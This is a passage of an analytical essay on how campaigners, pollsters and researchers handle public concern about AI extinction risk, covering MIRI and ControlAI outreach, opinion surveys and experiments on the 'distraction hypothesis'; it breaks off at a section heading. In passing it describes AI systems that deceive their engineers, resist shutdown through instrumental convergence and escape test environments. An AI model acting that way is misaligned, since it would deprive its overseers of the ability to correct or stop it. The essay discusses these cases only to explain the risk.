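The most convincing practical argument is that if most people who fear extinction talk about something else, the few who mention it look like cranks. Leahy and Gabe say that people often told them they were a minority in the AI safety community, partly because others kept quiet. MIRI reports that many people at more diplomatic organizations agree with it in private. The 2023 statement worked against this problem because hundreds of people signed it together, so nobody had to go first.

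MIRI holds its staff to strict rules on candor. According to its *Communications in Hard Mode*, they may not use arguments they consider weak, even persuasive ones, or ask for more than they want in order to settle for less. MIRI accepts that some people will dismiss it or stop inviting it as a result. Soares adds that he is talking about the content of a warning, and that an arrogant tone can still put people off.

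### Why a substitute worry may bring a substitute remedy

The public can get what it asks for on a concrete AI issue while the danger of losing control of AI remains as great as before. If a campaign about data centers succeeds, a state might make the operators pay more so that households pay less for electricity, but the computers would go on training the same models. If people object to air strikes chosen with AI, the military might require an officer to sign off on each strike. That might save lives, but it would do nothing about an AI system that deceives the engineers training it.

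Soares makes this argument about deepfakes and even AI-assisted bioterrorism, while granting that the remedies overlap a little. MIRI adds that politicians trade concessions, so a bill usually gets weaker before it becomes law. A worldwide halt to advanced AI would cost companies and governments a great deal. Nobody would accept that cost to prevent deepfakes, and MIRI thinks legislators will insist on a halt only if they understand that the alternative is everyone's death, including that of their own children.

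How much this matters depends on which remedies would work. One reader who disagreed with Leahy and Gabe roughly guessed that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 35%, and that it would fall to 5% with a good regulatory agency that could demand safety measures and proof that they work, or to 3% with a fully coordinated international stop of at least ten years. On these numbers, regulation would achieve 30 of the 32 percentage points of risk reduction that a stop would. A campaign that used chatbots and suicide to win support for such an agency would then have achieved most of what a campaign for a stop could, which is roughly what Trippenbach and colleagues hope for. If MIRI is right that only a halt would work, the same campaign would have achieved almost nothing.

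Soares also argues that there may not be time to spend many years moving people from familiar worries to concern about superintelligence. This counts against a slow campaign, but a short deadline is also a reason to pass whatever laws can be passed now.

Measures far short of a ban can still address catastrophic risk. Besides a halt, MIRI asks governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the rules and controls they would need to stop dangerous AI development if they later decided to. In March 2026 a group of British MPs proposed something similar in an amendment drafted with ControlAI's help. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency that threatened severe, large-scale harm. That power would be useful against a system that had escaped control, and it's hard to see a campaign about electricity bills or deepfakes leading to it.

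### Whether people can follow the argument

García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes how she explains the full argument for catastrophic risk to British legislators for ControlAI. She starts by saying that AI is "grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but an AI model learns from large amounts of data, and nobody can tell how it works by inspecting the result. Its developers therefore can't be sure what it will aim at. A system with almost any long-term aim also has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the aim if it is off. Specialists use the term instrumental convergence for this tendency of different aims to lead to the same sub-goals, which requires neither consciousness nor malice. If such a system were far more capable than people, they might be unable to stop it.

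No single step is very difficult, but a listener has to accept all of them. Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* describes many false starts in trying to explain them to the public both precisely and readably, and persistent disagreement among the staff about what audiences can follow. Many AI specialists don't know the argument either. Of the 111 AI researchers and engineers surveyed in Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), about 63% said they had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and the people least familiar with safety concepts were the least concerned. Field infers that explaining the concepts should come first. But people who are already worried may seek out the concepts, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from an AI safety fellowship.

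Attendees at the Harvard talk about the book, held on March 11, 2026, answered an anonymous survey before and after hearing the argument at some length. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then talked with him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. In the survey, attendees estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". They also rated their confidence in this answer and their agreement with the 2023 statement.

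About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* breaks down their answers by how much they said they had known about the subject beforehand. (One further person had known nothing.)

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Same | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
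| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

The 20-point rise in the median estimate makes the change look larger than it was, because the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most people chose the same range both times.

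The striking result for newcomers rests on the nine people who changed their answer, all of whom raised it. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, that would happen by chance once in $2^9 = 512$ times, so it was probably not luck. They may have found the argument convincing, or they may have given the answer that seemed expected after an hour with its author. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them had left unimpressed, the results would not show it. The survey also asked about prior familiarity only at the end, when a good talk might have made people feel they had known very little. The self-described experts moved the other way, if at all, but only two of the ten changed their answer.

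The Harvard audience was also unusual. It started at 50%, and 93% of it already agreed with the 2023 statement. When a 2023 survey asked AI researchers a nearly identical question, without the assumption that companies proceed unimpeded, the median answer was 5%. Without a comparison group, such as similar people who heard an hour on AI and jobs, the Harvard survey can't show that talking about extinction works better than talking about a more familiar concern. No one checked whether the change lasted beyond the evening. Soares and Kestin wrote up the results themselves, and they acknowledge most of these limits.

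### What British legislators signed

ControlAI's staff wrote to British legislators without an introduction, offered to brief them and asked them to support a statement. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2026) estimates that 80–85% of those she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. She recalls parliamentary staff and MPs warning her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but about a third of the legislators she had briefed by May 2025 signed. By early 2026 ControlAI's sign-up rate was close to one in two, according to *ControlAI’s 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026).

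So the warning was wrong, but the signatures are weaker evidence than they might seem. The statement attributes the fear of extinction to Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and chief executives. The signers themselves say that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and they call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. They don't call for the prohibition that ControlAI wants and now raises in its meetings. García Martínez advises campaigners against simply asserting that AI poses an extinction risk, because a listener will doubt a stranger who says so. Instead, she shows legislators the 2023 statement and its list of signers. Citing the experts is honest, but it means that ControlAI has mainly tested whether legislators trust famous experts, not whether they accept the argument itself.

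The strength of ControlAI's results is also disputed. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) compares the campaign with eight others in Britain. It reports that about three full-time staff won 125 signers in the 16 months to May 2026, or about 94 a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign with a similar approach, averaged about 45 a year. The comparison comes from people who disclose that they collaborate with ControlAI, and it counts all kinds of legislators together. Only about 46 of ControlAI's signers were MPs. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on the European Union, gained the support of 87 MPs in about 12 months, although it had a popular cause and well-connected leaders.

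A critic who commented on *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, an essay by the originator of ControlAI's plan, made a more telling comparison. The critic counted 35 MPs among the signers in early 2026. In February, 33 MPs had signed a parliamentary motion on protecting children and vulnerable adults from chatbots. Warnings of extinction had therefore drawn about as many MPs as a present harm, but it is unclear how much work went into the motion. The critic also searched for public remarks on AI by five of the signers and found only one speaking about superintelligence. The essay's reply is that it meant only to show that legislators would listen to talk of extinction, which experts had said they would not do. That is true, but an MP risks very little by signing, and none of this shows that signers would vote for a law that hurt the AI industry.

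### Disbelief

One objection to stating the catastrophic risk directly is that most people will not believe it. The message test in which extinction came last is consistent with this, though respondents had no chance to hear an explanation. García Martínez met disbelief even in longer conversations. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". A legislator was sure that a company's board would stop any project whose risks were unacceptable.

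She answers the first kind of doubt by describing real cases in which AI systems deceived people or resisted being shut down. Engagious similarly found that a real incident made catastrophe more plausible to its focus groups. She answers the second by asking whether boards always prevent harm. This suggests that disbelief often rests on a particular assumption that a speaker can find and question. Doing so takes time and a patient speaker, so it is possible in a briefing but not in an advertisement.

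Some people also doubt the motives behind the warnings. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who called for more research in the 1950s to delay regulation. He argues that AI companies are doing the same by flooding the public with talk of future risks. Legislators raise a simpler objection with García Martínez, that chief executives exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to attract investors. She replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. More staff warned the public in September 2026. These examples are a good answer to the charge that the warnings are insincere. Companies could still benefit from the warnings, but they have little to gain from MIRI's version, which ends with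 governments shutting down their main business.

### Resignation

People may also believe the warning and give up. Halfway through one briefing, a legislator stopped García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now brings up possible next steps earlier in the meeting. The campaign group PauseAI warns volunteers in its *Communication strategy* that dread makes people passive and that fatalism is comfortable, because someone without hope has no duty to act. It tells them to stress that countries have banned technologies before and that the public supports a pause.

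Some people who hear about the risk of extinction from superintelligence do act on it. Andrea reports that more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain used ControlAI's online tools to write to their legislators about it. That figure counts only people who found a campaign site and stayed on it, so it doesn't measure how many others heard the same message and did nothing.

None of these campaigners has measured resignation directly. The Harvard survey comes closest. As attendees' estimates of the risk rose after the talk, the share who strongly agreed that reducing it should be a global priority also rose, from 73% to 85%. If the talk had mainly produced despair, their interest in reducing the risk should have fallen.

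## The case that public concern is shallow or misinformed

Decades of political science research give some reason to doubt that the public has real concern about AI, or could come to have it. Campaigners who talk about jobs and those who talk about extinction both assume that it does or could. On the sceptical view, most people have no settled opinion on AI. They tell pollsters whatever comes to mind and take their lead from events, parties and figures they trust. Some people in industry, government and the press go further and call the fear of AI a panic, which they blame on false claims or on people who stand to gain from it.

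### Expecting extinction but ranking AI low

The best evidence for shallowness is a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, taken between May 29 and June 3, 2026, and published in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). It found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A full 25% held the first view without doing the second. The other combinations follow by subtraction:

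| | AI among top two issues | AI not among top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks extinction by AI is likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 69% | 73% |

About 7% of voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction ranked it among their top two priorities, compared with about 5% of other voters. Both figures are rough because of rounding, but voters who expected extinction seem only slightly more likely to prioritize AI. Most of the voters who ranked AI that highly didn't think extinction was likely, so they presumably had other worries about it.

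The words "don't care" in the headline still go too far. A voter who names the cost of living and health care might put AI third, and a voter who fears losing a job to AI might simply answer "the economy". Top-issue questions are also hard on every distant danger. When Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters in June 2026 to name the most important political issue in their own words, 34% said the economy and 1% said climate. AI was not among the answers listed, but neither was nuclear war, which Americans had told Rethink Priorities was the likeliest cause of human extinction. (Some of the 3% who said "war" may have meant it.)

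People may also put other issues first because they expect the danger to be distant. In the Rethink Priorities survey, far more people thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within fifty years than within ten. Someone who expects a disaster in 2070 can reasonably vote based on this year's rent. Others may feel powerless because they think that no government could stop AI or that neither party would try. To tell these people apart from those who don't care, a pollster would have to ask the 25% when they expect extinction and whether they think anyone can prevent it.

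The Argument's analysts think the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their lives. Lakshya Jain, who directs its political data, compares it with *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights. Polls had shown that ending it would be unpopular, but gave little idea of how badly this would hurt Republicans once it happened. In the AI poll, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. If Jain is right, the 25% have a real belief that could suddenly start to matter, though a more sceptical possibility is that many of them had no such belief until a pollster asked.

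### Answers made up on the spot

That suspicion about polls goes back to Converse's *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964). Converse used a study that had put the same political questions to the same Americans several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side twice, and 10 in 20 would have done so by tossing a coin. He proposed that some people have a fixed opinion and the rest answer at random. If the share with a fixed opinion is $s$, the share who take the same side twice is

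$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

For this to equal 13/20, $s$ must be 0.3, so only three people in ten would have had a real opinion.

Converse thought the changes were random because people's first answers predicted their third answers just as accurately as their second answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second answers should have predicted the third more accurately. His model of random change fitted almost perfectly on one abstract question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. It fitted the other questions less well, apparently because a few people had really changed their minds. People who had brought up an issue unprompted gave much steadier answers about it.

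Pew's totals can't show how steady each person's answers about AI are, but they give a rough sense of how many people could be answering at random. In June 2026, only 9% of Americans said they were more excited than concerned, the least common of the three main answers. If people without an opinion chose each answer equally often, they could make up at most 27% of the sample, three times that 9%. The true share could be higher, since people without an opinion may prefer the middle answer, that they feel both equally, but most of the public doesn't appear to be answering at random.

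Zaller and Feldman (1992) offered an explanation that suits AI better in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*. They argued that most people have reasons on both sides of most issues and answer from whichever reasons come to mind at that moment. They cite a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans would let communist reporters into the United States. Among people first asked about letting American reporters into Russia, the figure was 73%, presumably because that question made them think of fairness. It would be a mistake to treat either figure as the true opinion.

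Americans seem to have mixed feelings about AI. In a March 2026 survey by Blue Rose Research (2026), 57% of respondents said AI was advancing too fast, while 44% were optimistic about its future and 41% were pessimistic. Someone who likes using a chatbot but fears for a daughter's career could honestly say both that AI is advancing too fast and that they are optimistic about it. That worry is real, but how much of it shows up in a poll will depend on what the earlier questions were about.

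### Taking the lead from parties and experts

Many of these reasons come from politicians, journalists and experts, whom political scientists call elites. In Zaller's model, from *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), whether people receive a message depends on how closely they follow politics, and they accept it if it fits their existing leanings. When polled, they sample from what they have accepted. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, one consequence is that when party leaders disagree in public, their attentive supporters split along party lines, while people who pay little attention do not.

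This fits the United States in early 2026, when neither party leaders nor the public had yet divided clearly over AI. Renbarger (2026), in *US Public Opinion Is Shifting Hard Against AI*, reviewed 13 polls and found that scepticism was solidly bipartisan. In September, President Trump gave a very clear cue by calling the alarm an "AI Hoax" (L.A. Times, *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning*, 2026). If Zaller's model is right, Republicans who follow politics closely should be the first to become less worried.

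Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested how easily political messages move opinion on AI. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They randomly assigned participants to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by a fictitious politician, or to a control group that read none. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Reading three paragraphs could therefore shift opinion, but a majority wanted intervention whichever statement they read.

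Two details fit the idea that people answer from whatever is on their minds. All three statements, even the optimistic one, raised support for redistribution, perhaps because just reading about automation made people think of those who would lose from it. And although 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition on the subject, only about 3% signed one on Change.org. The 43% clearly doesn't measure how many people care, and neither does the 3%, because clicking through to another site is a nuisance.

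Another result fits less well with Zaller's model, in which people accept what suits their leanings. The positive and negative statements each had more effect on people who started out with the opposite view of the technology, perhaps because their views had more room to shift. The fictitious politician also had no party, so the experiment can't show what happens when a real leader takes a side.

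The history of American opinion on AI is a bigger problem for the idea that elites shape it. Talking Points Memo's *The Grand AI Disconnect* points out that elite discussion, big news outlets and advertising had mostly been favourable to AI for years, while the public came to dislike it. Zaller later concluded, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), that his model remained sound but that he had understated the force of opinions that elites cannot easily shape. Distrust of AI may be one of them.

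Even when people do adopt their concern about AI from others, that doesn't make it foolish. As with climate models, hardly anyone can check for themselves whether an AI system might escape control, so the soundness of their concern depends on whether the people they trust know the subject.

### Attention that comes and goes with events

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" in American politics, in which a problem suddenly becomes prominent, briefly holds public attention and then fades from view, still largely unsolved. Interest falls partly because people begin to see what a solution would cost. If concern about AI follows this cycle, each scandal will produce brief alarm, then boredom.

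Concern about AI in Pew's polls has not followed this pattern. It jumped in 2023 and stayed up. But Downs was writing about attention, and people can stop thinking about a danger while still believing it exists. Attention to AI does jump with the news. Zvi reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning in September 2026, the pollster David Shor found that the importance voters gave AI had risen as much in a week as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

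Political scientists call an event that can do this a focusing event. By Thomas Birkland's definition, as given in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), such an event is sudden and fairly rare, it causes or reveals possible harm to a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because many disasters fail to hold attention and nobody can tell in advance which ones will. A single event is usually not enough, and experience of similar events has to build up.

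Unlike Downs, Birkland thinks a burst of attention can have lasting effects. In *After Disaster*, he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that outrage at the visible damage from the *Exxon Valdez* spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill clean-up. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident led to less change because its effects were intangible and nuclear politics was already polarized.

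By this comparison, the dangers that worry specialists most may produce few events that hold the public's attention until one of them does enormous damage. A teenager's death or an air strike on a school is sudden and has named victims. Job losses build up slowly, more like the COVID-19 pandemic, which DeLeo and colleagues say did not meet the definition. An AI model's escape from a test environment is sudden, but if nobody gets hurt it resembles Three Mile Island more than an oil slick.

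Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, argues that public attention would not help much anyway. Once AI becomes a prominent issue, he expects voters to blame it for whatever already angers them, including unemployment from any cause, and politicians to attach it to the causes they already had. He therefore advises keeping policies that need precision, such as safety rules for the most advanced models, out of the public eye for as long as possible. But his examples are mostly of politicians, who have long fitted new issues to old causes, so they don't show that voters' worries about AI are really about something else.

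Responding to events is not a sign of shallowness either. Few Americans had firm views on oil tankers before the Exxon Valdez spill in March 1989, and those who wanted stricter rules afterwards had learned something true about tankers. An event misleads people when it is unrepresentative or when they get the facts wrong, so each case has to be judged by what it shows about AI.

### The claim that fear of AI is a panic

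Critics were calling concern about AI a panic well before 2026. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) defines a "technopanic" as an intense response by the public, politicians and academics to a technology. A technopanic could be justified under that definition, so anyone who uses the word as a criticism still has to show that the fear is mistaken.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until May 2026 and still co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, has made this charge most prominently. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, and he blamed politicians who gain from fear in an election season. Earlier, he accused the AI company Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's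 *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article sympathetic to him. Regulatory capture means companies bend rules to their own advantage, in this case by backing safety requirements that smaller rivals can't afford.

Sacks has called loss of control and widespread job loss legitimate worries that people have exaggerated beyond the evidence. In January 2026 he described American pessimism as a "self-inflicted injury" in the race with China (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). He cited a survey in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. The survey doesn't show which country's view is right.

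Several Washington Examiner articles are harsher. *Panic! At the Data Center* attributes hostility to data centers mostly to "misinformation and social panic", though some of the facts about their effects are in dispute. *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday’s nuclear power opposition* blames demagogues, social media and foreign influence, and warns that the United States could throw away its lead in AI as it did in nuclear power. In *America’s AI doomers are doing Beijing’s work* (2026), Nathan Leamer points to Chinese state media that complain about the electricity American data centers use.

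The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes many of the same restrictions without calling the fear a panic. ITIF (2026) called a proposed ban on superintelligence "a profound mistake" but granted that advanced AI raises real questions. Its president, Daniel Castro, argues in ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) that the country can't lead in AI if its people oppose the data centers AI needs. His argument is about the harm of acting on the fear, and it could be right even if the fear is well founded.

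The charge about interested parties is weaker than it looks. Sacks thinks that AI companies talk up the danger to get regulation, while Kayser-Bril thinks they do it to delay regulation. Both explanations are plausible, which suggests that motives are a poor guide here. The critics have interests too. Sacks has made his career investing in technology companies, and Leamer runs an organization called Build American AI. Zvi, who shares the fear of extinction, adds that AI companies discourage their employees from talking about it, which would be odd if the companies were trying to scare the public.

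The evidence of foreign influence is thin as well. *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday's nuclear power opposition* cites about 200,000 fake Chinese accounts on the social network X, but only 200 of them were assigned to slow American AI. Those accounts and the Chinese state media articles don't show that any American changed their mind. Chinese outlets may have picked up complaints about electricity bills because Americans were already making them.

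"Panic" is also a strange word for the public's concern. Voters may be wrong about the danger, but 94% of them leave AI out of their top two issues, so they are not panicking. PJ Media's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026) cites a September poll, in which 63% of Americans said AI has the potential to "destroy humanity", as evidence of a dramatic change of mood. But the earlier poll it uses for comparison asked about data centers, so the two can't show a change. Saying that AI has the potential to destroy humanity is also a much weaker claim than saying that it is likely to.

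The charge that people have their facts wrong is stronger. In *Don't Panic*, Higgins (2026) notes that most people once worked on farms and that machines replaced them without causing lasting mass unemployment. This is a fair warning against assuming the worst about jobs, but it has no bearing on misuse or loss of control. People may also see effects of AI where there are none. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they know had lost a job to AI, but Axios notes that research suggests the actual share of job losses is smaller.

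But those two figures measure different things. Suppose that each respondent knows 100 workers and that AI has cost 3 workers in every 1,000 their jobs. If the losses are spread at random, the chance of knowing at least one such worker is

$$1 - 0.997^{100} \approx 0.26$$

About a quarter of young people could truthfully say yes even if AI had replaced very few workers. Some respondents have probably blamed AI for layoffs that had other causes, but the poll can't show how many.

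People misunderstand how AI works. Battiston and colleagues offered three explanations of how chatbots operate and paid for correct answers, but only 24% chose the right one, fewer than would have done so by guessing. Better information could make people more worried, though, rather than calm them. In the American survey that asked what a chatbot does with a question, the most common mistake was to think that it looks up the answer in a database. A machine that only did that would be much less likely to deceive its makers or escape their control than the systems companies are building.

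## Whether talk of extinction and talk of present harms compete

People who campaign about AI's present harms often complain that talk of extinction gets in their way. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how public debate handles risk, gives two examples from 2023. *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. A week later, the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought that people worried about an AI apocalypse were obsessed with one kind of catastrophe and ignored many others.

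Researchers use the term "distraction hypothesis" for the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Some critics mean that after reading that AI might end humanity, people will care less about biased software or deepfakes. Others mean that newspapers, governments and funders will give less space, time or money to present harms when extinction is in the news. Either claim could be true without the other, since voters might worry about both dangers even if their parliament has time for only one bill.

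The claim about individuals matters to everyone who campaigns on AI. If warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms, MIRI and ControlAI are reducing support for other campaigners. If stories about present harms make people care less about extinction, the campaign on jobs and children that Trippenbach and colleagues propose could make the danger they fear most even easier to ignore. Concern about either could also increase concern about the other.

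### The headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about individuals in three experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting any data. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

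Participants in each experiment were randomly assigned to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with the opening lines of its article, about AI as an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity as a whole. A second read five about immediate risks such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. Real headlines differ in style as well as subject, so Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite all of them in the style of the *New York Times*.

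Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed up how likely an outcome is with how much it would matter. In the second experiment, they asked separately how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how significant their impact would be. The third experiment included all three questions.

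The table shows how the headlines about existential risks changed people's ratings:

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
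| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually count a result as significant if the p-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, of which three or four would pass that threshold by chance even if all were false, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

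The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The change was small but appeared in both experiments that used this scale. Ratings of immediate risks rose in six of the seven estimates, although only one of the rises is statistically convincing. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate risks, those ratings should have fallen.

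The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate risks. It only just misses the adjusted threshold, and a supporter of the distraction hypothesis could reasonably point to it. But the third experiment, which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to check the earlier results, produced a rise of 0.11. The unadjusted p-values imply that each figure has a standard error of about 0.15, so the number of standard errors between them is

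$$\frac{0.11 - (-0.42)}{\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.15^2}} \approx 2.5$$

Two experiments measuring the same effect would disagree this much only about once in 80 times. The disagreement may come from how the second experiment was done, since half its participants were British and each person rated only one statement about immediate risks. It could also be chance, because comparing several pairs of results makes a disagreement this large more likely to turn up.

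The third experiment's margins of error are between 0.25 and 0.3 points on the 1–10 scale, so ratings of immediate risks are unlikely to have fallen by more than about 0.2 points on any of the three questions. This limit on the size of any effect is better evidence than merely failing to find one. Reading a few headlines about extinction does not noticeably distract people from AI's present harms.

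Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones, but this conclusion is less certain. Gilardi repeats it in the University of Zurich's press release about the research, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Participants did think immediate risks were more likely. But the three questions did not measure worry, and someone can be sure that AI will spread misinformation without worrying much about it. Participants also rated the impact of existential risks about as high as that of immediate risks, and even of AI's benefits. People are unlikely to think a catastrophe for humanity would matter no more than biased software, so the impact scale probably did not capture how bad they thought each outcome would be.

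The researchers do not seem to have been hoping for this result. The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* notes that Hoes wrote of "sci-fi doom" when announcing the findings, and someone who describes extinction that way probably has little wish to defend the people who warn about it. The essay goes too far, though, in calling the distraction claim simply untrue, because the experiments tested only whether it holds for individuals.

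### Competition for space, time and money

Participants in the headline experiments could rate every risk as highly as they liked, but institutions have to choose which risks get their attention. If a news site publishes ten stories a week about AI and three are about extinction, seven are left for everything else. But if the extinction stories attract readers, the editor might commission more AI stories, including some about present harms. Whether extinction stories crowd out other subjects depends on how much the total grows.

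*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI as if it were human, makes the same distinction between individuals and institutions. According to the review, Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make AI's documented social and environmental harms less visible.

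*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers one version of the claim about institutions, that talk of existential risk makes AI seem more powerful, which attracts investment and distracts from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the fast development that followed made people worry about existential risk. Even if the talk did attract investment, it is not obvious why more investment would distract anyone from present harms.

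Another version is about technology executives, who may resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves. The paper accepts that this could distract from present harms, but questions whether talk of existential risk gave the executives their influence. It adds that companies have shown strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

These are good objections, but they show only that the critics have not proved their case. Testing it would require comparing what newspapers printed, funders paid for and parliaments debated before and after a burst of attention to extinction, such as the one in May 2023. Even then, the effects of the warnings would be hard to separate from those of ChatGPT, which was spreading at the same time.

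### Whether present harms crowd out extinction

Campaigners who want to start with jobs or children need to know whether talk of present harms changes concern about extinction, but the evidence on this reverse effect is much weaker. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about immediate risks and plotted its ratings of existential risks, but their article doesn't estimate how the headlines changed those ratings. The 1,063-person message test by Trippenbach and colleagues measured which messages people found compelling, not how the messages affected their other concerns.

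The nearest randomized evidence is an experiment on AI and energy use. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Two groups read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does. Two others read that AI could reduce energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and the fifth read nothing. The two groups in each pair read nearly the same text, but one version cited a scientist or a scientific study and the other cited a news article.

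Participants then rated how AI would affect the environment on a scale from −100 (negatively) to 100 (positively). The average was 8.5 in the group that read nothing. The negative texts lowered it by 29 points, and the positive ones raised it by 21. Whether the information came from a scientist or a journalist made hardly any difference. Only the preference for an AI-enabled fridge differed detectably between the two, and with so many outcomes, that could easily be chance.

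The negative texts also made people gloomier about AI's effect on humanity in general, by 10.5 points on the same scale, or 7.7 points without adjusting for differences between participants. Ratings of AI's effect on people's own lives and work fell by nearly 6 points each, but these drops were statistically significant only with that adjustment. The positive texts had no clear effect on any of the three ratings.

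Brodeur and colleagues call this a spillover from the environment to broader attitudes. That may be right, but climate change also harms humanity. People who had just read that AI makes it worse could have lowered their second rating for the same reason as their first. They may not have become more worried about extinction or loss of control, which the survey did not ask about. Still, there is no sign that worrying about the environment made people feel better about AI in other ways.

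Another result is better evidence that people treat AI as a single thing. After reading about software that saves energy in buildings, people without a paid chatbot subscription said they were more likely to buy one, by 8 points on a 200-point scale, even though the text had nothing to do with chatbots. If approval can spread from one kind of AI to another, disapproval probably can too.

The policy questions were narrower. The negative texts raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by about 5 points, but this result is statistically significant only in a test that looks for change in the expected direction alone. Brodeur and colleagues did not ask about safety rules, so their experiment can't show whether reading about AI's electricity use makes people more willing to support tests for dangerous models, as a campaign using such stories would hope.

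### When campaigners want people to forget about a takeover

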